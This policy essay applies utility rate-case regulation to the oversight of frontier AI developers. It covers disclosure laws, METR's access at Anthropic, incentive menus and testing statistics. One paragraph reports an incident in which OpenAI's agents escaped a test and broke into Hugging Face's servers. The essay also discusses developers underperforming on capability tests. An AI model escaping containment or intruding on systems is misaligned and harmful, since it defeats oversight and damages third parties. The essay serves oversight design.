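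SCANA's customers had already paid about $2 billion toward reactors that never produced electricity. When Dominion Energy bought SCANA in 2019, regulators left customers to pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years. Kevin Marsh, SCANA's former chief executive, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud and went to prison for two years. Stephen Byrne, the executive in charge of the project, received a 15-month sentence. Two Westinghouse executives also pleaded guilty, one to lying to the FBI.

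South Carolina's commission could demand evidence and question SCANA's witnesses under oath, but it could not ask about a review it did not know existed. Perfect accounts would not have helped either, because SCANA was hiding a forecast. If the commission had required every company to hand over any outside assessment of a project, SCANA would have had to produce the review, openly claim privilege, or lie. Even a claim of privilege would have revealed that the review existed.

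### Whether experience narrows the gap

Fremeth and Holburn tested whether better-informed regulators make different decisions. They collected data on 947 rate increases and 218 rate decreases for 190 investor-owned electric utilities in 48 states from 1980 to 2000. For each utility and year, they estimated how the chance of an increase or a decrease varied with the commissioners' average time in office and the size of the commission's staff. They controlled for interest rates, the utility's investment, political conditions and lasting differences between states and between utilities.

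In a typical year, a utility had a 24 percent chance of a rate increase and a 5 percent chance of a decrease. When commissioners had served about 2.8 years longer than the average of 3.9 years, an increase was 2.3 percentage points less likely and a decrease was 1.9 points more likely. Commissions with larger staffs also cut rates more often. In states that funded a consumer advocate's office, increases were 10.2 points less likely, but decreases were not clearly more common. That fits the argument that outsiders can do little until a utility discloses its financial records.

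The study did not measure information directly, so experienced commissioners might have grown friendlier to consumers rather than better informed. Fremeth and Holburn checked for this by testing whether experience led to more rate cuts where industrial customers were strong, and found the opposite. But the link between experience and fewer increases is fairly weak, and is significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-sided test. A lower price is also not necessarily more accurate. The results support keeping experienced staff, but they don't show that experienced staff would have uncovered something like the Bechtel review.

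A new AI agency would have no experience, and what its staff learned about one generation of models might not apply to the next. Commissioners' experience seemed to matter more for rate cuts in states where a single utility dominated, perhaps because they had fewer companies to compare. An agency overseeing a handful of developers would also have few companies to compare, so losing staff to those developers could hurt it badly.

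### What AI laws make developers disclose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. It recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and more public information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows much of that approach.

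Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

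New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

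The European AI Act gives regulators more power to get information from firms. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand further information and can evaluate a model itself, using the source code if necessary.

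| Rate-case tool | Closest duty in AI law | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof on the applicant | None, because developers do not need approval before release | The regulator needs its own evidence to object |
| Standard filing | Safety frameworks in the three states, model reports in California, technical documentation in the EU | Developers choose most of the tests |
| Uniform accounts | The EU's list of what documentation must contain | Developers keep no common record of tests |
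| Written questions | The European Commission's information requests | The state laws rely mainly on scheduled reports |
| Protective order | California's rules on redactions | Outside experts have no right to read the full version |
| Audit | Annual audits in Illinois, Commission evaluations in the EU | The Illinois audits start only in 2028 |

The most serious gap is probably that AI developers do not bear the burden of proof. An AI agency is like a utility commission trying to cut prices, since the developer can carry on while the agency looks for evidence. A numeric limit would not change this unless the law also required developers to show that they were below it.

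### What METR saw at Anthropic

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much more than these laws require. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It analyzed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

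Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. By Brinsa's account, they would not have been surprised if the answer were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. So even with this much access, METR could not give a precise figure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that something had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

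Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help every competitor go faster, which might be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's business. But Anthropic decided what to remove and had a commercial interest in the result. In a rate case, the commission would ultimately decide what could be redacted, and experts for other parties could read the redacted material under a protective order.

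METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, in both its public and private versions. Brinsa writes that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but gave readers little idea how close to two it was. Unlike SCANA, Anthropic showed its reviewer the less favorable version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

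Limited access restricts what an evaluator can do. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to test the model. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Reviewing a company's reasoning can still be useful without much testing. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the report's conclusion was not adequately supported, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

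These arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. Chan and Huamani report that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but uses access and computing credits that AI companies provide. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An agency could adopt the equity rule, but it would also need a legal right to the evidence in case a developer withdrew access.

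### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

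The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. The company had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

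OpenAI did not describe the violations in detail, so outsiders can't reliably tell which of the two accounts is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. SB 53 might not reassure them, because it protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. An employee who answers a data request in a rate case is safer, because the company is legally required to answer and the commission can settle in advance what is confidential.

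### What to require before setting a number

Rate-case practice suggests that an agency should take the following steps before it sets a limit, though most of them are untested on AI developers.

1. The developer has to show that it is below the limit. If its evidence is missing or unconvincing, the agency treats it as above.
2. Every developer files the same information, including the baseline, the harms it counted, the range of uncertainty and the models it uses only internally.
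3. Developers log every safety test in a common format, including tests they abandoned and runs that went badly.
4. The filing lists every internal or outside assessment that bears on the estimate, including any that lawyers commissioned. If the developer withholds one as privileged, it still has to say that the assessment exists.
5. Staff can send written questions, and a named senior employee answers them under oath by a fixed date.
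6. The agency receives everything without redactions. It decides what the public may see, and independent experts can read the rest under a protective order.
7. Auditors chosen by the agency can inspect the records and test the models, including unreleased ones.
8. Employees can speak to the agency and its evaluators without risking their jobs, under confidentiality rules that the agency has settled beforehand.
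9. A developer that learns something that would change its estimate corrects the filing within days. In South Carolina, this would have applied to SCANA as soon as Bechtel's team gave its dates.

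## Making accurate forecasts pay

Filing rules can force a developer to hand over its evidence, but they can't stop it from choosing the most flattering forecast the evidence allows. Utility regulators face the same problem when a company forecasts its costs. Economists have therefore looked for payment rules under which a company earns the most by reporting what it expects. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used such a rule for more than a decade and then dropped it.

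### Why honesty costs money

Suppose a unit of gas costs a utility either $8 or $10 to supply, and the regulator doesn't know which. If the regulator pays whatever cost the company reports, a company with costs of $8 will report $10 and make $20 million on 10 million units. To get an honest report, the regulator has to let the company make at least that much by telling the truth. Economists call this profit an information rent.

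Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator in this position. The regulator announces in advance the price and subsidy that will follow each report, and chooses them so that no company gains by misreporting or has to operate at a loss. It can also shrink the rent by requiring a company that reports $10 to charge a higher price. If sales then fall to 8 million units, a company with costs of $8 can gain only $16 million by reporting $10. But if costs really are $10, customers pay more and buy less than they should. The regulator accepts some of that waste to pay less rent.

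In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator never sees the company's actual costs. Real regulators usually see them afterwards, but can't tell whether the company had low costs to begin with or worked hard to lower them. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, added this hidden effort to the problem.

A regulator can pay a company a fixed price or repay whatever it spends. Under a fixed price, the company keeps every dollar it saves, so it works hard to cut costs, but a company with naturally low costs makes a large profit. Repaying all costs prevents that windfall but removes the reason to economize. Laffont and Tirole showed that the regulator can do better by offering both contracts, along with some in between, and letting the company choose. A low-cost company picks the fixed price because it expects to spend less than that, while a high-cost company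 prefers to have most of its costs repaid. The regulator learns from the choice which kind of company it is dealing with.

The low-cost company still makes some profit, because it could take the other contract and let its costs rise. To make that contract less tempting, the regulator weakens the high-cost company's incentive to save. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between learning the company's information and getting it to produce efficiently. They also note that the best contracts share overruns in a fixed proportion. For example, a company might bear 40 cents of each extra dollar, whether it overspends by a little or a lot.

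### Ofgem's menu

A regulatory menu is a set of paired targets and rewards under which each firm does best by reporting its true forecast. Ofgem introduced one in 2004 while reviewing the revenues of the companies that run Britain's local electricity lines. Frontier Economics' *Using EDB AMP forecasts under a DPP framework* (2014), a consultants' report for New Zealand's network companies, explains why. The British companies wanted to increase investment by up to 40 percent in total, and many had not justified the increase convincingly. Yet in the first three years of the existing price control, the multi-year settlement that limits their revenue, they had spent nearly 12 percent less than Ofgem allowed.

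Ofgem's consultants estimated what each company needed to spend. Call that estimate 100, the company's own forecast *b* and its eventual spending *c*. These formulas closely reproduce Ofgem's menu:

**allowance = 80 + 0.25*b***

**company's share of any saving = 0.9 − 0.005*b***

**side payment = −2.5 + 0.175*b* − 0.00125*b*²**

**gain = share × (allowance − *c*) + side payment**

The gain is what the company has left after covering its spending. If the estimate is £100 million, a gain of 4.5 means £4.5 million.

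| | Reports 100 | Reports 110 | Reports 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 105 | 107.5 | 110 |
| Share of any saving | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Side payment | 2.5 | 1.625 | 0.5 |
| **Gain if it spends 100** | **4.5** | 4.25 | 3.5 |
| **Gain if it spends 110** | 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.5 |
| **Gain if it spends 120** | −3.5 | −2.75 | **−2.5** |

A company that expects to spend 100 gains 4.5 by saying so and only 3.5 by reporting 120. A company that expects to spend 120 loses 2.5 if it is honest and 3.5 if it reports 100. Putting the first three formulas into the fourth shows that this holds for any cost:

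**gain = 69.5 − 0.9*c* + 0.0025*c*² − 0.0025(*b* − *c*)²**

The forecast *b* appears only in the last term, which is zero when the forecast is right and negative otherwise. The company therefore does best by reporting what it expects to spend. It also still has a reason to save, because after reporting 100 it keeps 40 pence of every pound it cuts from its spending.

The side payment is essential because without it a company could gain by overstating its forecast. A company that spends 100 would gain 2 by reporting 100 and 3 by reporting 120, because the larger allowance outweighs the smaller share. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears appeals against Ofgem's decisions, made the same point about a later version of the menu in *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015). Under that version, a company expecting to spend 100 would do best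 to report 100 with the side payment, but 130, the highest figure the CMA considered, without it.

Each forecast gives the company a different straight line relating its spending to its gain. All the lines touch one curve from below, and a company that forecasts honestly picks the line that touches the curve at its own cost. Evans (2010) explains that regulators can use straight-line contracts this way whenever the payment falls as cost rises and the curve bends upward.

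Ofgem's published table differs from the formulas by no more than about 0.15. For a company that reports 110 and spends 100, the table gives 4.3 and the formulas give 4.25. For an accurate forecast of 125, the table gives a loss of 3.8 and the formulas a loss of 3.9. The rewards for accuracy were modest relative to a company's overall profit. Ofgem's *Electricity Distribution Price Control Review* (2004) put the cost of capital at 4.8 percent and said that companies whose costs matched their allowances could earn up to 5.0 percent under the menu.

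### How the menu performed

The early results were encouraging. In the price control that began in 2005, some companies' forecasts were as much as 35 percent above Ofgem's estimates. In the next one, from 2010, the largest gap was about 12 percent, and two companies forecast less than Ofgem did. Frontier Economics give the menu some of the credit. In 2004 Ofgem announced the menu only after the companies had filed their forecasts, so most had little chance to respond to it. By the next review they understood it. The companies still spent less than their allowances, and Frontier could not say whether they had become more efficient or had kept inflating their forecasts.

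Ofgem then extended the menu to nearly all spending in a new round of eight-year controls, which began in 2013 for transmission and gas distribution and in 2015 for electricity distribution. It also rewarded companies with convincing plans by letting them settle early, with less scrutiny. In electricity distribution, such a company also received an extra 2.5 percent of its total spending. Companies cut more than £2 billion from their first electricity distribution forecasts, and Ofgem attributed the cuts partly to this fast track.

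By 2018 Ofgem could compare the forecasts with what companies had spent so far and expected to spend by the end of the controls. *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reports that forecasts were between 1 and 23 percent too high, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had fast-tracked the companies. If companies had reported their best estimates, some groups' forecasts should have been too low. Ofgem acknowledged that part of the gap could reflect real savings, but it suspected that companies had also forecast more than they expected to spend.

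CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned, found several causes of the underspending that had little to do with the companies' honesty. Wages and materials had cost less than expected, which could push many companies' spending below forecast at once. Developers of new power stations had delayed or canceled projects, so transmission companies did not need to build the connections. The companies had also generally improved their service, so they did not seem to be saving money by neglecting their networks. But CEPA had at most four years of data for each of the eight-year controls.

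CEPA also listed conditions for the menu to work. One is that the regulator estimates costs independently, or at least that companies believe their forecasts can't influence the estimate. This is probably the menu's weakest point. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 reports 110 and so persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate from 100 to 101. With the 2004 formulas scaled to the new estimate, the company's gain rises from 4.5 to about 4.7. The penalty for an inaccurate forecast depends on the square of the error, so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing, and any influence over the estimate makes some exaggeration worthwhile. In practice, Ofgem relied partly on company forecasts, especially in transmission, where it had few similar companies to compare.

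The companies also have to be neutral about risk. Frontier Economics gives the example of a company with an even chance of spending 100 or 120. Under the 2010 menu, it would lose 2.25 on average if it reported its true expectation of 110, and 2.5 if it reported 120. But reporting 120 would reduce its worst loss from 6.75 to 6.5, so a cautious company might exaggerate its forecast.

CEPA's third condition is that the return Ofgem allows on capital equals the company's cost of capital. If the return is higher, the company can profit from spending more, a problem known as the Averch-Johnson effect.

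The penalties for exaggeration were also very small. In Ofgem's example from the 2013 gas distribution menu, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned £12.1 million. It would have earned £12.4 million with an accurate forecast, so overstating its costs by £20 million reduced its earnings by only £300,000.

Ofgem also changed the 2015 electricity menu after companies had filed their plans. Originally, a company would break even if it forecast exactly the costs Ofgem thought efficient. Later adjustments lowered Ofgem's estimates so much that no company would have earned a reward, so Ofgem moved the break-even point from 100% to 102.9% of its estimate. Ofgem calculated that the smaller penalties cost customers about £290 million, but argued that good forecasts deserved a reward and that comparing companies' costs had saved customers more than £700 million. British Gas,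 which pays the network charges, appealed because it believed the change could not improve plans that companies had already filed. The change might still have encouraged better future plans, but it gave companies reason to doubt that the published terms would last.

### What replaced it

According to the trade magazine Utility Week, Ofgem concluded that the menu had failed to stop companies from submitting excessive forecasts and did not account for the quality of their plans. Ofgem proposed to drop the menu and the fast track from the next round of controls. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) covered the controls that began in April 2021. The electricity distribution control began two years later.

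Ofgem proposed scoring each company's plan on cost and quality, with rewards or penalties of up to 2 percent of the company's allowance. It also wanted to give companies a larger share of savings where it could estimate costs independently. In one illustration, a company plans to spend £600 million on work that Ofgem can price independently and £400 million on work it can't. The company keeps half of any saving on the first part and none on the second, for a weighted average of 30 percent. The economics consultancy Oxera (2020) describes a version for electricity distribution in which the company's share depends on Ofgem's confidence in the cost estimate. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) includes this version alongside the reward for good plans.

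Britain's water regulator, Ofwat, also gave up its menu, after the CMA found that the menu would not have made forecasts more accurate. Under Ofwat's replacement, a company that expects to spend 110 percent of the regulator's estimate loses 6 percent if it forecasts 110 and only 5 percent if it forecasts 100. That encourages companies to forecast low even when they expect to spend more.

British regulators still aim to reward companies for accurate forecasts. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) has a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". The decision applies to the gas and transmission price controls, which run from April 2026 to March 2031 according to Oxera's *Ofgem's RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision*.

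Frontier Economics still defended the menu. It thought the menu had made companies put more work into forecasting, and recommended it to New Zealand as cheaper than examining every forecast in detail. Its clients were network companies that wanted the regulator to make more use of their forecasts. CEPA considered a version with larger penalties, which it thought would reveal costs better if companies behaved as the theory assumes. Ofgem had drafted a version like this, in which the £20 million error would have cost £2 million instead of £300,000, but it never found out whether that would have worked. The British experience is therefore stronger evidence against weak penalties and estimates that companies can influence than against menus in general.

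### What an AI agency could score

An AI agency could run tests, though it could not check the forecast probability of a catastrophe the way Ofgem checked spending. Suppose each test independently has a probability *p* of failing. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests with no failures, the agency can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests with no failures. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

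Software can run 30,000 tests, but they have to be independent and resemble real use. An agency may learn little more from 30,000 rewordings of one attack than from a few hundred. A yearly limit on catastrophes is far harder to verify, because each test takes a year of operation.

The agency could still make the developer's payment depend on its forecast, as Ofgem did with a penalty proportional to the square of the forecast error. Meteorologists have scored probability forecasts in a similar way since Glenn Brier proposed the method in 1950. They count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability.

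For rare events, though, the incentive to report honestly almost disappears. Suppose the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and the developer reports 1 in 10,000. Even if the agency charged $1 billion times the squared error, the lie would raise the developer's expected penalty by only $810 a year. Other scoring rules penalize the lie more, but the developer would owe nearly all of that penalty after a catastrophe, when it might be unable to pay.

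An agency could do better by scoring forecasts of events that happen often enough to count. Three kinds look usable:

- **Test results.** Before the agency tests a new model, the developer forecasts the score on each test of dangerous capabilities. The agency has to run the tests itself, because a developer that forecast a weak score could make it come true by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities.
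- **Safeguard failures.** The developer forecasts how many of the agency's attempts to get around its safeguards will succeed. With a true rate of 1 in 100, 10,000 attempts would produce about 100 successes, enough to expose a forecast of 1 in 1,000.
- **Incidents.** The developer forecasts how many incidents of a given kind will occur in the next six months. If it also does the counting, it can score well by not looking, so the agency should prefer incidents that customers or outside researchers can report.

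A small menu of payment plans could work for the safeguard tests. In a hypothetical example, the agency makes 10,000 attempts and offers the developer two plans. The first gives the developer a $10 million credit and charges it $400,000 for each successful attempt. The second gives it a $6 million credit and charges $200,000. At 20 successes, the developer gains $2 million under either plan. A developer that expects 10 successes would gain $6 million under the first plan and $4 million under the second. One that expects 30 would lose $2 million under the first and break even under the second. If the developer cares only about the average result, the agency can tell from its choice whether it expects more or fewer than 20 successes. A cautious developer might choose the second plan even if it expects slightly fewer than 20.

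An AI agency would need money to fund the credits, perhaps from license fees. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) studies Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator that can't pay or charge the firm, and finds conditions under which a price cap is the best policy. By analogy, an AI agency without money to offer might do best with a plain limit. It could offer faster review instead of money, as Ofgem did, but a developer racing to release a model might understate the model's risks to get it. The agency would have to test the forecast before granting the faster review.

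Audits could support the menu. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), the regulator audits companies that report high costs and orders refunds if actual costs turn out lower. An AI developer is tempted to understate risk, so an agency would concentrate its audits on the lowest estimates.

The British record also suggests that an agency should keep its own estimates separate from the developer's forecasts. If it built its estimates from the developer's tests, it would repeat Ofgem's mistake. The agency could offer larger rewards for forecasts it can check independently, as Ofgem's replacement scheme does, and no reward for forecasts it can't check that way.

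Good forecasts of frequent events would still provide little information about the rarest ones. A developer might predict safeguard failures accurately but misjudge how many people will try to build a weapon or how much damage they would do. Developers might also perform worse on purpose if good results led the agency to tighten the limit, the ratchet effect that a later section covers. Frontier Economics suggested that New Zealand first run a menu on paper, so that companies could see what they would have won or lost. An AI agency could likewise score forecasts for a year or two before attaching money to them.

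### Licenses that work as bets

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of menus directly to AI. It starts with the problem that an ordinary pass-or-fail test can attract bad models. If the test wrongly passes 5 percent of the models that should fail, the developer of a bad model will pay the entry fee and take the test whenever a pass is worth more than 20 times the fee. For a market worth $1 billion, the fee would have to be at least $50 million to deter that developer.

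They propose a menu of licenses instead. Each license limits what a developer may earn from its service, depending on how the service performs in the regulator's tests. The regulator doesn't need to see inside the model. The regulator wants developers that meet the requirement to expect a profit and those that don't to expect none after paying the fee, so that the second group stays out voluntarily.

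One version works like a series of bets. Suppose the rule requires a service to respond safely more than 90 percent of the time. The license starts out worth the entry fee, the developer chooses how much to bet, and the regulator caps the license's final value. At one possible bet size, each safe response raises the value by 5 percent and each unsafe one lowers it by 45 percent. A service that is safe exactly 90 percent of the time breaks even on average, since nine gains of 5 percent offset one loss of 45 percent. At 95 percent, the license gains an average of 2.5 percent per test, and at 85 percent it loses an average of 2.5 percent.

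Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can separate the two groups perfectly if and only if any random mixture of failing services also counts as failing and a technical condition about boundary cases holds. A rule that limits unsafe responses to 1 percent each for cyberattacks and biological weapons breaks the first condition. If one model fails 1.5 percent of the time on cyberattacks and 0.1 percent on biological weapons, and another has the opposite results, neither meets the rule. But a developer that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability fails 0.8 percent of the time on both, and passes.

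The expected value of a license for this mixture is the average of the expected values of licenses for the two models. If the mixture can make a profit, at least one of the failing models can too. The regulator must either license that model or exclude a service that meets both limits.

A limit on a single average avoids the problem, but a checklist of separate limits usually doesn't. This matters for AI risk, where separate limits for several levels of harm otherwise look practical. The problem is less severe when evidence is plentiful, because the proof concerns a license that depends on a single draw of evidence. With thousands of results for each kind of request, an agency could estimate both failure rates and distinguish the mixture from either model. For rare harms, it would have too few failures to do this.

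Singh and colleagues tested the licenses on image classifiers that had to identify birds in photographs with often misleading backgrounds. The license for a model that relied less on the background grew to its cap of 250, while the model that relied on it more could not earn back its entry fee of 15. In a simulated fairness test, some developers just inside the limit stayed out because the regulator's measure overstated how unfair their services were. None of the experiments involved a frontier model or a catastrophic risk.

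The 3/*n* bound also applies to the betting licenses. If the limit is one failure in 10,000, even the largest bet can gain only about 0.01 percent from each clean test. At that rate, raising the license's value to 20 times the fee takes 30,000 clean tests in a row, and one failure would reduce it to zero.

The guarantees also assume that developers know how their services will perform and care only about expected profit. In the betting version, the test results must be independent too. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real developers may be cautious, make mistakes or coordinate with each other, and that high entry costs could favor the largest companies. They warn that the mathematics could make a badly chosen requirement seem legitimate. The regulator would also need the power to charge an entry fee and cap a developer's revenue, or to impose equivalent penalties based on test results,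 which would probably require new legislation.

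## Testing the evidence in a contested hearing

Payment rules can reward an honest forecast only where the regulator can later count what happened. Otherwise, the agency has to judge the evidence itself, and it will probably do that better if someone with money at stake is looking for flaws. The US Copyright Royalty Board relies on this kind of scrutiny. Its three judges hear from record companies, songwriters and publishers on one side and music services on the other. Both sides can afford prominent economists, and both hold contracts and listening data that the judges need.

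### Pricing a market that doesn't exist

For internet radio, the judges must set the rate that "a willing buyer and a willing seller" would have negotiated. Nobody can observe that negotiation, because a service that pays the statutory rate can play any recording without asking, so the judges imagine a market with no statutory license. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings and Ephemeral Recordings* (2007) defines the buyers as the services, the sellers as the record companies, and the product as the right to play everything a company owns.

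To estimate the price, the parties submit contracts, called benchmarks, from a similar real market and adjust for the differences between the two markets. Contracts with on-demand services such as Spotify are an obvious choice, since these services have no statutory license for recordings and must negotiate with each record company. But they let listeners pick the song, which makes the music worth more than on a service that picks for them.

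*Identifying an “Effectively Competitive” Market* (Strickler, 2025) describes how the two sides argued over that benchmark for the 2016–2020 rates. Strickler, the Board's economics judge, co-wrote the decision. SoundExchange, which collects the royalties for record companies and artists, relied on the economist Daniel Rubinfeld, who assumed that the ratio of royalties to subscription prices is the same in both markets. On that assumption, if an on-demand service charges $10 a month and pays half a cent per play, an internet radio service that charges $5, and whose subscribers listen as much, should pay a quarter of a cent.

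Pandora's expert, Carl Shapiro, argued that the rate should reflect price competition. An on-demand service needs every major record company, because its subscribers expect to find any song. Sellers of such "must have" catalogs don't compete with each other, and their combined price tends to be higher than a monopolist's. An internet radio service chooses the songs, so it can play more from whichever company offers a discount. Pandora had already made such a deal with Merlin, a group of independent labels.

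The judges used parts of both arguments. They ruled that their imaginary market had to be "effectively competitive". For subscription services, they started from the on-demand contracts and subtracted 12 percent to account for the lack of competition. This lowered SoundExchange's figure from 0.25 to 0.22 cents per play.

At first the judges were puzzled that economists could reach such different figures by persuasive reasoning, but they decided that each model "reflected only a portion of the marketplace". Strickler thinks such experts often disagree honestly, because they start from different assumptions about how the market works. Cross-examination is useful because it forces each expert to state and defend those assumptions.

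Even after the adjustments, the evidence usually supports a range of figures, known in American ratemaking law as the zone of reasonableness. The judges may pick any rate within that range if they explain why.

### The 2007 webcasting rates

The case over webcasting rates for 2006 to 2010 took 48 days of testimony and filled 13,288 pages of transcript. SoundExchange asked for 30 percent of a service's revenue or a fee per play, whichever was greater, with the fee rising from 0.08 cents in 2006 to 0.19 cents in 2010. The Digital Media Association, on behalf of AOL, Yahoo and other large services, offered 0.025 cents per play, or 5.5 percent of revenue if a service preferred. Five small webcasters wanted to pay 5 percent of revenue.

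The judges rejected all the revenue formulas, partly because economists for both SoundExchange and the large services agreed that payments should rise with the amount of music played. The judges also relied on a services witness's concession that parts of the services' definition of revenue were unclear.

SoundExchange's economist, Michael Pelcovits, calculated the amount by starting from on-demand contracts and subtracting the value of choosing the song. Adam Jaffe, for the services, used the lower fees webcasters paid to songwriters and publishers. The judges thought songwriters' fees came from a different market with different sellers, and they adopted SoundExchange's per-play figures.

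The small webcasters argued that a young industry needed royalties tied to revenue. But they called only one witness, Kurt Hanson of AccuRadio, and offered no evidence of where to set the cutoff for "small". The judges replied that they "cannot guarantee a profitable business to every market entrant" and that protecting weaker firms would be a policy decision outside their legal standard.

A hypothetical station shows what was at stake. It averages 1,000 listeners around the clock and plays 15 songs an hour, which comes to 131.4 million plays a year, counting each song once per listener. It takes in $300,000 a year, about the same as its expenses.

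| Terms for 2010 | Royalty on 131.4 million plays |
|---|---|
| Large services' proposal, 0.025 cents per play | $32,850 |
| Rate the judges adopted, 0.19 cents per play | $249,660 |
| Later settlement for larger internet-only services, 0.097 cents per play | $127,458 |
| Later settlement for small internet-only services, 12 to 14 percent of revenue | $37,000 |

Under the adopted rate, the station would owe more than four-fifths of its revenue. On June 26, 2007, many webcasters went silent for a day in protest, and members of Congress introduced bills to overturn the decision. In 2008 and 2009 Congress passed two Webcaster Settlement Acts, which did not set a new rate but let SoundExchange negotiate different terms on behalf of all the record companies and artists. The settlement rates in the table came from a deal in July 2009. For larger internet-only services, the deal roughly halved the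 2010 fee per play but required them to pay 25 percent of revenue if that was more.

The judges may well have estimated the market price correctly. But the protest was mostly about whether small stations should have to pay a market price at all, which cross-examination could not settle. An AI agency would face a similar problem if its law told it to find an "acceptable" risk without saying acceptable to whom. The hearing could test the estimates, but the losing side would take the argument about acceptability to the legislature.

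### Streaming royalties for 2018 to 2022

Songwriters and publishers receive a separate royalty from on-demand services. For 2018 to 2022, the judges applied an older legal standard that required reasonable rates and listed goals such as a fair return for the writer. Economists on both sides modeled how songwriters, record companies and services would divide their joint profits. The judges voted two to one, with Strickler dissenting, to raise the songwriters' share of service revenue in steps from 10.5 percent to 15.1 percent.

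The judges also changed an alternative calculation based on what a service pays record companies. By 2022, publishers would receive either their share of the service's revenue or 26.2 percent of its payments to record companies, whichever was greater. The judges removed an earlier cap on the alternative, which was 80 cents a month for a standard subscription. Suppose a service takes $10 a month from a subscriber and pays record companies $6. The revenue share gives publishers $1.51 and the alternative gives them $1.57. If the record companies negotiate an increase to $7, the alternative rises to $1.83, so the service owes publishers more too.

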